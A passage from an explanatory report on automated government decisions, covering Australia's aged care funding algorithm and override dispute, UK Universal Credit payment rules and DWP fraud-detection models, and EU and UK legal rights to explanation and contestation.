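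In October, DEWR began inviting people in batches to claim compensation for incorrect cancellations, but anyone who thinks they qualify can apply without an invitation. The 2022 law that changed "must" to "may" also required the department's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on fairness, transparency and bias in employment services. More than four years later, the framework was still a draft, on which DEWR had consulted the public in September 2026.

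### How the aged care tool sets funding

Support at Home, which began in November 2025, pays for nursing, physiotherapy, cleaning and other help so that older Australians can stay in their homes. An assessor visits each applicant and enters answers about her health and daily life into a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then puts her in a funding class, which determines how much care she can buy, and a separate algorithm gives her a priority category, which determines how long she waits for the money.

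The size of an aged care package and the wait for it both matter, because a person can die before the package arrives. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during a ten-month wait that the algorithm had classed as acceptable.

The funding algorithm follows fixed rules, according to the Australian National Audit Office's report *Aged care single assessment system*. It does not learn from past cases, so the same answers should always produce the same class. In an invented example, one class covers scores from 30 to 39 and the next starts at 40. A woman who scores 39 gets the lower class, even if her assessor can see that she falls more often than the questionnaire records.

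According to Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman*, the questionnaire combines 11 previously validated measures, which compounds their error rates. If each measure were right for 95% of people and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only about 57%. Fewer than 43% of people would get the wrong funding, since a small error in one measure often leaves the class unchanged. Still, testing each measure separately is not enough to show that the combined result is sound. Aged Care Insite also reports that an expert who helped design the system is unhappy with it.

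The Change.org petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* was started by someone whose partner has a brain tumour and relies on physiotherapy to keep walking. A reassessment moved the partner from the third of four levels in the old scheme to the third of eight in the new one, with much less support. This is one family's account, but it suggests a difficulty for any scoring system. If treatment keeps someone mobile, a question about mobility may make them seem to need less treatment. A good clinician would notice this, but could have acted on it only before the new programme began.

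### The dispute over overrides

Assessors lost the power to override the algorithm's result when Support at Home started. According to the petition, which cites emails obtained under freedom of information law, the health department had warned the minister, Sam Rae, three days before the launch that assessors would not have this power. In February 2026 Monique Ryan, an independent MP and a doctor, asked Rae in parliament whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*).

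The department defends a fixed result by arguing that funding is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently and fairly. This argument has some merit. Two assessors can see the same person differently, and an articulate family may persuade one of them to be generous, which leaves less money for others. Suppose a budget of A$100 million funds 4,000 people at A$25,000 each. If assessors added A$10,000 to one package in five, the average would rise to A$27,000 and the same budget would cover about 3,700 people. The other 300 would wait longer without knowing why.

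But this is a reason to limit overrides rather than forbid them. The law could require written reasons or a second signature, or cap the extra cost. It could also let assessors reduce a package that was plainly too large. Consistency is worth less if the tool consistently gives too little to people with a particular condition.

Overrides would also give the government information it now lacks, because an aged care assessor who thinks the result is wrong has no decision in which to record that. If assessors could depart from the result and had to record why, the department would soon see how often they did so and for which illnesses. The 27% of job-seeker failures that Services Australia rejected is a useful warning about providers because its officials could disagree with them.

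The petition also cites an investigation by the television programme *Four Corners*, which found that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care that assessors had agreed they needed. These deaths are a grave failing, but they happened before the algorithm began setting funding, so they are evidence about shortages and delays, not about the tool. In October 2025, just before the change, about 113,150 people were waiting even to be assessed, for an average of 53.5 days.

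### Why reviews can't measure the tool's accuracy

Complaints about the assessments are increasing significantly, according to Aged Care Insite. The outcomes of requests for review can be a misleading measure of the tool. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that officials close 600 requests. They change 130 decisions and affirm 90, while 210 people withdraw, 100 have no right to this kind of review, and 70 requests end in other ways.

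In this example officials decide 220 cases and change 59% of them. That percentage would be a misleadingly high estimate of how often the tool gets assessments wrong, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a bad result, and those who persist to the end probably have the best cases. The department's assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If the number was similar in the tool's first year, the 130 changed decisions would be less than 0.1% of the total. As an estimate of the error rate, that figure would be misleadingly low, because most people with a wrong result may never ask for a review.

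A decision changed on review doesn't always mean that the algorithm failed. The assessor may have entered a wrong answer, or the person's health may have got worse since the visit. A decision that officials affirm may still be a bad one. A reviewer who has to apply the same scoring rules can correct the answers and run the tool again, but if the answers were already right, she will get the same class. Ferrari Zumbini described this problem with hospital waiting lists.

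The withdrawals would be the hardest group to interpret. Some of the 210 people might have got what they wanted through a new assessment, while others might have given up, moved into a nursing home or died. The 100 requests from people with no right to ask would also need checking, because an ill older person may well leave the paperwork to a daughter who lacks the formal authority to act for them. Estimating the tool's error rate would require independent clinicians to reassess a random sample of people, including those who never complained, without seeing the tool's result.

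### The Ombudsman's findings and the government's response

Complaints led the Commonwealth Ombudsman to open an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation and called for human oversight and a review process that older people can use. The Ombudsman's report came out on 26 October, the day the job-seeker penalties resumed.

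The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors could not change an outcome even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and the public could not find out how the answers led to the result. He called the tool a "technological black box". Its rules were fixed, which normally makes software easier to inspect, but the department had not published enough about it.

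The Ombudsman also found that the department had not followed two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One was to give people affected by automated decisions a route to review, a plain-language explanation and access to the rules and algorithms. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before his report. He welcomed this but was not yet sure that independent specialists could work out a person's result from it. Unless they can, families cannot have an expert check the calculation and must rely on the department's word.

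His investigation did not test whether the tool's clinical results were right or how often they were wrong. It therefore supports the criticism that the system is unaccountable, but does not establish whether it is inaccurate. A tool could be right for nearly everyone and still treat the remaining few unreasonably if they cannot get their results corrected.

The department defended the tool by citing 22,000 live trials of its questions in 2023 and the 200,000 assessments of 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool, under earlier legislation. His objection is fair, particularly after the job-seeker case, where software that had once matched the law no longer did. Even if the trials show that assessors can answer the questions reliably, they may not show that the answers lead to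 the right amount of care.

He recommended a law that would let the responsible officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department only noted this recommendation and referred to a narrower procedure for escalating complex cases. In June, the government had already changed how officials can correct errors in funding assessments, but HelloCare considered the change inadequate.

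In its November interim report, a Senate committee called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). The committee found that flawed scoring was causing severe delays in care and raising costs. The Senate has also passed a bill to restore human control, but according to the petition, the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives.

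The government instead plans to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, and expects to publish the results in the first half of the year. The new route may well help someone with a rare disease that the questionnaire doesn't cover, but it is less suited to systemic errors. If the scoring gave too little weight to early dementia, for example, the error would affect thousands of people, so their cases would not be exceptional.

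This dispute is a harder test for the weak form of the sufficiency claim than the job-seeker cancellations were. The cancellations broke the law, and the weak form covers only schemes that a valid law authorises. The aged care tool has a legal basis, and people can ask for a review. But the law that authorises the tool also stops assessors from correcting it, and a challenge is hardly effective if the official who hears it agrees but can do nothing.

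The National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support, is moving towards computer-guided tools that generate a budget after an assessor has recorded someone's needs, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. Critics call this "robo-planning". A participant could in principle challenge what the assessor recorded, the formula that turns those needs into money, or the final budget. If she can only have the assessment redone, a reviewer may correct a missed diagnosis, but she can't challenge the formula. If a tribunal can set a different budget, it can compensate for a bad formula in her case, but everyone else's budget will still depend on that formula.

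## Universal Credit in the UK: automated steps that carry no right of appeal

British claimants can appeal to an independent tribunal if the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays them too little Universal Credit or demands money back. But DWP chooses whom to check, and sometimes stops their payments, before it makes any decision that a tribunal could hear. It is now testing AI for the first of these steps. In May 2026, 8.4 million people lived in families receiving the benefit, according to the Resolution Foundation's *What’s gone wrong with welfare?*

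### How wages become a monthly award

Universal Credit runs in monthly assessment periods, which normally begin on the same day of the month as the original claim. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) sets out the calculation. DWP adds up the household's standard allowance and any amounts for children, housing and needs such as disability, then subtracts part of the month's earnings.

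Employers report each wage payment to the tax authority, which passes the figure to DWP. The regulations base the award on "the actual amounts received in that period". If no report arrives, the regulations treat the person's earnings as nil. An official can set a figure aside if it is wrong or late, but an accurate figure that leads to a strange result normally stands.

Parents, and people whose health limits their work, can earn some money before their benefit falls. In 2020 this work allowance was £292 a month for a single parent who also received help with housing costs, and each pound earned above it reduced the benefit by 63p. Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady with a young daughter, earned £472 a month and qualified for a maximum of about £950. At the 2020 rates, the software would subtract 63% of the £180 she earned above the allowance, or £113.40, and award her about £837.

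### Two pay days in one period

Johnson's employer paid her on the last working day of the month. Her assessment period ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next, so it usually contained one pay day. But 30 June 2018, for example, was a Saturday, so her pay would have come on Friday the 29th. The period from 31 May to 29 June then contained two pay days, and the next one contained none.

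With two wages in one period, she appears to earn £944. The deduction rises to £410.76 and her award falls to £539.24. In the next period she appears to earn nothing and receives the full £950. Over the two months she gets £1,489.24 instead of £1,673.20. She loses £183.96, which is 63% of one work allowance, because she cannot use the allowance in a month without wages. She also has to pay the rent in the lean month, and claimants in her position described overdraft fees, expensive loans and court fees to prevent eviction.

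An official who checked Johnson's award would have found no mistake, because the software had applied the rule correctly to accurate data. Johnson and three other single mothers instead sought judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. The High Court ruled for them in January 2019, holding that DWP had misread its own regulations. DWP appealed, arguing that it could not automate millions of monthly awards if someone had to work out which month each wage belonged to.

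In June 2020 the Court of Appeal accepted DWP's reading but still ruled for the women. It found that the government had acted irrationally by not providing another way to calculate their earnings, as Hall explains in *UC and ‘double payment’ of wages*. Irrationality is hard to prove in English law, since judges don't overturn a policy merely because they would have chosen a better one.

Meers's *Fatally upsetting the computer* traces the problem to the design of the Universal Credit computer system. That design is hard to separate from the regulation. A clerk applying the regulation by hand would have produced the same award, but DWP defended the regulation by pointing to what the software needed. Parliament had allowed ministers to write rules that averaged earnings over a longer period, but they had chosen not to. Averaging would have protected Johnson, although it created false debts under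 Robodebt.

### What the ruling changed, and for whom

The government laid new regulations before Parliament in October 2020. Since 16 November that year, DWP has been able to move one of two monthly wages into a different assessment period when this gives a more accurate result, according to Osborne's *UC and ‘double payment’ of wages*. The change came 31 months after the first two women started their cases. It also helped people who had never complained, whereas the first tribunal rulings on Robodebt helped only the people who brought the cases.

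The new rules are narrow. In an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the minister described them as a response for people who receive two calendar-monthly payments in one assessment period. Many workers are instead paid every four weeks. The Upper Tribunal's *LG V Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2021) concerned a woman with 13 pay days a year, so at least one assessment period a year had to include two of them. Unlike Johnson, she is paid in every period, so she can normally use every work allowance, but her benefit still drops sharply in at least one month a year.

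Awards from before the change were also a problem. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023), an Upper Tribunal judge set aside four decisions from 2020 about another claimant as unlawful and told DWP to make them again. DWP had made two of them after the Court of Appeal's judgment. The claimant had to go to a tribunal and then to the Upper Tribunal over the effect of a case that others had already won.

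### Reconsideration, then a tribunal

A claimant who disagrees with a decision about her entitlement must first ask DWP to look at it again, a step called mandatory reconsideration. If DWP doesn't change the decision, she can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which is independent and can replace DWP's decision with its own. Either side can then appeal to the Upper Tribunal on a point of law.

The charity Child Poverty Action Group points out in *You reap what you code* (2023) that to use this route well, a claimant needs to know the rules and how DWP applied them to her. Johnson could at least compare her payslips with her award, but someone whose award is wrong because two DWP records don't match may have nothing to compare.

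An appeal also can't do much when a decision is correct but based on incomplete information. Claimants missed out on an estimated £3.7 billion in 2025-26 because of their own errors, such as not reporting a change that would have raised their benefit. The National Audit Office treats the lower payments as lawful because people have no legal right to the higher amount until they give DWP the relevant information or evidence.

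First-tier Tribunal decisions, like those at the first tier in Australia, do not bind other cases. During the pandemic, DWP relaxed its checks on new claims, and it later reopened about 900,000 awards. Its policy was to correct any errors retrospectively and recover the money. Stevens, in *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, explains that this can be unlawful, because the law allows officials to revise an old decision only on certain grounds. The charity knew of claimants who had successfully challenged such decisions, and DWP had not appealed. Stevens wrote in February 2024 that DWP planned the same blanket approach for its newer reviews.

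### Checks that begin before any decision

Those newer reviews are the Targeted Case Reviews. DWP has a strong case for checking claims because it overpaid an estimated 8.5% of Universal Credit spending in 2025-26, or £6.7 billion, and attributes most of that to fraud. The rate was 9.7% a year earlier, so its controls may be helping.

The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes how a review worked at that time. Software picked claims at random or by simple rules based on signs of error. A review agent read the file and messaged the claimant's online account, giving her two weeks to provide evidence. If she missed the deadline, DWP could suspend her payments. The agent then interviewed her by phone and either closed the review, arranged a correction or referred her to fraud investigators.

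A claimant has no right of appeal against a suspension. As Stevens explains, her legal remedy is judicial review, so she has to persuade a court that DWP misused its power to suspend. She can appeal only after DWP has decided what she is entitled to and she has asked it to reconsider. She cannot appeal the selection either, because it does not change her entitlement.

Suppose DWP suspends an award of £836.60 a month for three months, then finds that the claim was correct and pays the £2,509.80 it held back. There is now no wrong decision to appeal, although the claimant may have fallen behind on her rent. Stevens reports in *Risky business* that an earlier DWP team suspended payments for months after flagging people as a high fraud risk. Kate Osamor, a member of parliament, said that 29 of her constituents had contacted her about suspended payments.

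Most people whom DWP reviews have claimed correctly. It completed 924,000 reviews in 2024-25 and found 20% of the claims incorrect, so roughly 740,000 people with correct claims were reviewed. Charities told the National Audit Office that DWP asks for a great deal of information and may not make the process easy enough for vulnerable people. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review and concluded in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* that their accounts raise significant questions about fair process. The interviews can identify problems with reviews, but 22 are too few to estimate how common those problems are.

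It is unclear how well DWP chooses its targets. It found errors in 24% of a random sample of claims that year, more than in the targeted reviews. But DWP counts any error of 10p or more in the random sample, while it looks for larger sums in the reviews. According to DWP's own analysis, targeting raises the share of claims found to have errors by about 12 percentage points. In the same analysis, DWP accepts that the rules pick people with certain protected characteristics more often than their share of claimants, and defends this by saying that error rates in those groups are likely to be higher.

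### Whom the Advances model flags

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published the most about its Advances model, which checks for fraud in requests for early payment. In 2024-25, DWP compared how often the model flagged requests from different groups and how often staff refused the flagged requests. A figure of 2 means twice as often as in the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Model flags the request | Staff refuse a flagged request |
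|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The clearest problem concerns older people. The model flagged those aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but staff were much less likely to find fraud when they investigated the older group. For people over 65, the same ratio was 49, though they made up only 0.1% of the data. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* had already reported evidence of bias against older claimants when the model was still fairly new.

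The figures for foreign nationals are harder to interpret. Staff refused flagged requests from foreign and British nationals about equally often, as one would expect if the model worked equally well for both groups and fraudsters more often posed as foreign nationals. But DWP counts a flag as correct when an employee refuses the request, so if employees are more likely to suspect foreign nationals, their refusals will make a biased model look accurate. Even if the model is accurate, honest foreign nationals are more likely than honest British nationals to have to find extra evidence before being paid.

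DWP's method can also hide a problem. It calls a result "good" when both figures move in the same direction, so couples pass with both figures below 1. If staff refused half of the flagged requests from single people, they would refuse only 12% of those from couples. That is about eight checks per refusal for couples, compared with two for single people. By that measure, the model performs worse for couples than for people aged 55 to 65, a group for which DWP accepts that it performs badly.

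DWP had enough data to test for only one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, age, because too few of the people it had flagged answered its optional questions. It concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination and said it would retrain the model. "Minimal concerns" seems too confident, since the analysis did not examine the other eight characteristics, which include race, sex and disability.

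DWP released this information only after Parliament pressed for it. The department carried out a fairness analysis in early 2024 but withheld the results, saying publication would make the model less effective against fraud. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, asked for the results in January 2025, and DWP briefed its members in private that June. DWP published the newer analysis in July. When the Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects EU citizens' rights in Britain, examined the model in 2026, it discussed DWP's own assessment with the department and drew on documents from other public bodies (IMA, 2026).

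The model's benefits have been modest. DWP has said the model helped to more than halve fraud on advances, but its most senior official told the committee that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, as Trendall reported. Staff rejected around 7,000 requests after the model flagged them. The National Audit Office puts the saving at £4.4 million, or about £630 for each rejected request. DWP has no separate estimate of what the model cost to build and run.

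### What the promise that staff decide leaves out

DWP had four more models in development by October 2025. Three look for undeclared self-employed earnings, savings or partners, and the fourth is meant to help find errors in existing claims. In November 2026, IBTimes UK reported a test in which a learned model helps choose claims for Targeted Case Review. Under the older rules, an official could in principle say why the software had picked someone, for instance because she had reported no change in her rent for years. Officials may be unable to give such a reason when the choice depends on a learned model's score.

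DWP responds to worries about bias and stress by saying that staff will make all the decisions. This is credible for decisions about payments. Review agents completed about one case a day each in 2024-25, so they do not seem to be approving a computer's suggestions at a glance. The private contractor's agents must also pass any decision about entitlement to DWP's own staff.

Some evidence suggests that DWP's staff are under strain. Disability News Service's *Union report exposes how staffing crisis at DWP is harming ‘vulnerable’ claimants* (2026) describes a union survey with 4,744 responses. More than three quarters of respondents said there were too few staff, and one wrote that time pressure was causing more mistakes. The union is campaigning for more staff and the survey covered all of DWP's work, so it is weak evidence about the quality of case reviews.

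The objection about selection would hold even if staff were excellent, because by the time an agent makes a decision, the claimant has already had to gather documents, sit through an interview and perhaps live without her benefit. A model that selects claims for review can also put someone one step away from a fraud investigation, although the minister said in October 2026 that AI does not refer claims "directly" for one. The same answer, published by UK Parliament, lists Targeted Case Reviews among DWP's measures against fraud and error, and an agent who suspects fraud passes the case to investigators. Data protection law gives people rights over some automated decisions, but those rights may not cover software that only chooses whom staff will check.

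*DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit*, published by Disability News Service in December 2026, describes a claimant harmed by the review process itself. Jane (not her real name), a 64-year-old from Bristol, had a history of suicidal thoughts that DWP knew about. Her first review began in August 2024 and ended with a demand for nearly £2,000. The distress led her to attempt suicide, and her doctor warned DWP about the risk. DWP opened another review within three months, although it is supposed to wait at least six. It apologised, restarted that review in March 2026, and began another in November.

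Jane could have appealed against the decision behind the £2,000 demand, but she could only complain about the repeated reviews. She could complain first to DWP and then to the Independent Case Examiner, which handles complaints that DWP has not resolved. The examiner found that DWP had ignored her requests to speak to its welfare team, and recommended an apology and £100. DWP accepted the findings, and told her on the day of the examiner's decision that she would face no more reviews.

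## What European and UK law lets a person know and contest

A British claimant cannot appeal to a tribunal against being picked for a review. Data protection law looks more promising, because it governs how organisations use personal data both before and during a decision. The main statute is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI systems in sensitive areas such as benefits.

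In a hypothetical case, a city pays rent grants to tenants at risk of losing their homes. A machine-learning model estimates each applicant's probability of eviction within a year, and software pays the grant if the estimate is above 30%. One tenant's estimate is 24%, and she receives a refusal letter. Five sets of rules could matter to her, depending on where she lives.

| Provision | What triggers it | What it gives her | Position in December 2026 |
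|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | A ban with exceptions, plus human intervention, a chance to state her case and a right to contest | In force |
| GDPR Article 15 | Her own request | A copy of her data and, for Article 22 decisions, meaningful information about the logic | In force |
| AI Act Article 86 | A decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system that she considers harmful to her health, safety or rights | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear |
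| AI Act Article 14 | A high-risk AI system | No claim of her own, but developers must let people oversee and override the system | Postponed to December 2027 or later |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a right to contest | In force since February 2026 |

### When a score counts as a decision

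Article 22 allows fully automated decisions only when they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises them. Public agencies normally rely on a law. The article sets minimum safeguards only for decisions based on contract or consent. For the rest, it leaves the safeguards to the authorising law. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice largely closed this gap by holding that such a law must also provide at least human intervention, a chance to state one's case and a right to contest the decision.

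The bigger obstacle is that Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It covers the tenant because nobody at the city looked at her application. If an official had considered it and signed the refusal, the city could have argued that a human made the decision. European regulators say that a token signature doesn't count, but to show that the signature was a token one, she would have to find out how the official handled her application.

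The 2023 SCHUFA judgment made this argument harder to use. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. When the applicant asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and said that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to give a useful explanation, because the bank didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision.

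This reasoning extends fairly easily to a public body that acts on another body's score, but less certainly to software that selects people for checks. The Dutch childcare model, for instance, only determined whose file an official opened. A parent could argue that selection itself significantly affected her, since her payments might stop, but SCHUFA does not settle whether that is enough.

When DWP hides the British Advances model's score from an employee to guard against bias, the employee can hardly draw strongly on it. This also weakens the claimant's argument that the model made the decision.

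### What an agency has to explain

Under Article 15, anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them. If the organisation has made an automated decision of the kind Article 22 covers, it must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years lawyers disagreed about whether this required a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result.

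The Court of Justice mostly settled the matter in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

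The court also limited companies' ability to withhold information as a trade secret. A company that wants to do so must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides what the person may see.

The tenant could therefore ask the city which facts about her it used and how they produced the estimate of 24%, but the judgment does not give her a way to test the answer. In a survey of legal challenges to algorithms, Stewart (2026, in *Beyond Explanation*) makes a similar criticism of SCHUFA, that the court widened the meaning of "decision" without addressing whether people can test the system.

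### The British rules since February 2026

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. The old article banned most fully automated decisions, with listed exceptions. The new ones generally allow such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. A stricter rule remains for sensitive data, including the health data used in disability benefit decisions.

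The organisation must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply when there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Under the Act, organisations must consider how far profiling contributed to the decision when they judge whether human involvement was meaningful, and ministers can make regulations about what counts. The government could therefore widen or narrow the safeguards without a new Act of Parliament. British courts may take *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and *SCHUFA* into account, but neither judgment binds them because both came after Brexit.

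An older exemption may matter more to benefit claimants than the reform does. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, a government department can withhold the classification that a risk assessment system gave someone if the system is used to detect unlawful claims on public money and disclosure would stop it from working effectively. A claimant who requests her data because she suspects a fraud model flagged her may therefore receive everything except the flag.

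### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The rent grant model would be high-risk. The Act, unlike the GDPR, excludes software that only carries out rules people have written, so it probably would not cover Robodebt's averaging formula.

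Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Other provisions require agencies to assign oversight to trained staff with the necessary authority, and to tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. Evidence from practice is needed to show whether staff use this power well.

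None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through a regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for benefits and the other listed areas. The EU said that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. A system already in use on the new date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office that launches a model in 2027 could therefore use it for about three years before the Act requires the office to tell claimants about it.

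Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system (RGPD, *Article 86*). The right therefore still applies when an official makes the final decision, which fills a gap in the GDPR. The law firm Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* lists the exceptions, which include cases where other EU law already provides for an explanation.

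It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 today. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list it among the postponed provisions, so on a plain reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines "high-risk" has been postponed. The tenant could argue that the legislators listed the provisions they wanted to delay and did not include Article 86. The city could point to the rule on older systems, which seems to exempt operators from the whole Act for now. The city's argument looks slightly stronger, at least for systems already in use, but a court will have to decide.

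Even in full force, Article 86 would give her only an explanation. It contains no right to contest the decision, so she would have to find one in the GDPR or in national administrative law. The European consumer organisation BEUC wants explanations that let people challenge decisions effectively (*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026).

The Omnibus on AI did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. The European Commission had proposed rewording that article in a separate bill in November 2025.

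### Explaining a refusal and contesting it

An explanation lets the tenant understand why the city refused her, but she may still be unable to contest whether the refusal was right. She may know that the model put her risk at 24%, for example, but be unable to show that this is wrong. Stewart argues that most laws on algorithms require only an explanation. The organisation chooses what to disclose, and the affected person cannot check it.

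Computer scientists often recommend counterfactual explanations, which describe a change in the data that would have changed the result. They are easy to produce, most people can understand them, and the organisation can give them without revealing how its model works. The EU Court of Justice seems to have accepted something close to them in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish two uses of counterfactual explanations. One is recourse, where a person accepts the decision and wants to know what to change before she applies again. The other is contesting the past decision as wrong. An explanation that serves one purpose may be useless for the other.

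Suppose the city's records show that the tenant earns €1,900 a month and pays €760 in rent, which is 40% of her income. But her employer has cut her hours and she earns €1,520, so rent takes 50%. The city could truthfully tell her that she would have received the grant if she had two more children, but that would not help her. If it told her instead that she would have received the grant if rent had taken more than 45% of her income, she would see at once that the city had the wrong figure.

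Both statements are true of the model, and there are usually many more. The city chooses among them, and it has little reason to pick the one that reveals its mistake. For errors of this kind, Huang and Grote recommend the much simpler step of showing people their records and asking whether they are correct. The GDPR already entitles the tenant to get a copy of her data and have errors corrected. These rights may well be more useful to her than the explanation that lawyers have long argued about.

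Counterfactuals are most useful for showing discrimination. If a parent without Dutch nationality could have asked whether the childcare model would still have selected her had she been Dutch, a "no" would have been strong evidence of bias, but it would not have given her a defence against the debt.

One answer may not be enough, because a model can treat white women and Black men fairly and still disadvantage Black women. British law protects nine characteristics, so even with only one alternative value for each, there are 511 combinations to check.

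Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people put their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. Stewart proposes something similar, called counterfactual interrogation. A person who receives an adverse decision would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the same model, and could then try up to 50 variations. For fraud detection, where agencies fear that criminals would learn to evade the model, only licensed representatives would have access. DWP's worries about fraudsters would be a better reason to restrict access in this way than to refuse it to everyone.

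### One refused claim under two standards

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for the tenant's evidence. The triggering standard requires her to show a serious possibility of error so that a review begins, while the overturn standard requires enough evidence to reverse the decision. Their own definition of contestability uses the triggering standard. It is narrower than a full set of rights and procedures and refers only to the information a person needs to demand that a decision be revoked.

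Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define more precisely what makes a decision wrong. Applied to the rent grant, their definitions distinguish three decisions:

- The **normatively correct decision** gives the grant to a tenant who really would lose her home without it. The city cannot know this in advance.
- The **epistemically correct decision** gives it to her if p(x) > 0.30, where x stands for the true facts about her that the model considers and p(x) is the true probability of eviction for tenants with those facts.
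- The **actual decision** gives it to her if the model's estimate, based on the facts in the city's records, is above 0.30.

The decision can be wrong because the records are false, because the model estimates badly, or because this tenant differs from similar tenants in a way the model doesn't account for. Different evidence is relevant to each kind of error.

Her payslip shows that the records are false, which meets the triggering standard but may not meet the overturn standard. If the city reruns the model with an income of €1,520 and gets 33%, its own rule requires it to pay. If it gets 28%, the refusal stands even though the original income figure was wrong. She cannot know the result until somebody reruns the model, so a right to an explanation may get her a review without telling her whether she will win it.

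To test the estimate itself, the city could train 100 models on the same data with the same methods, all about equally accurate. Suppose 60 of them would refuse the tenant the grant and 40 would approve it. Whichever result is right, a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues call this disagreement predictive multiplicity and count it among the evidence that can justify a reversal. It seems better suited to triggering a review, because it shows that the refusal depended partly on chance, for example on arbitrary training settings, but not that she should have received the grant.

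She may also have a letter from her landlord threatening to go to court next month. The model has no input for the letter, so rerunning the model would not help. An official has to judge whether tenants with such letters face a risk above 30%, and needs the power to act on that judgement, which Australia's aged care assessors lack.

Counterfactual explanations usually fall short of the overturn standard. Suppose the city tells her that a tenant with the same record but €5 more rent would have received the grant. If two such similar people ought to get the same answer, one of the decisions is wrong, but it may be the decision to give the other tenant the grant. Freiesleben and colleagues prove more generally that such conflicts show an error somewhere near the person's case, but not that the decision about her was wrong.

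Their definitions hold the decision-maker only to its own aims, so the tenant can show that the city misapplied its 30% threshold, but not that 30% is too high. By the same test, the Dutch all-or-nothing demands were correct, since the tax authority's rule required them. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside.

For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 specialists in regulating and designing AI about, among other things, a French algorithm that flags benefit recipients for possible fraud. The specialists stressed that neither explanations nor challenges are effective if the policy behind a system conflicts with the values they are supposed to protect.

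### Access to evidence in 168 cases

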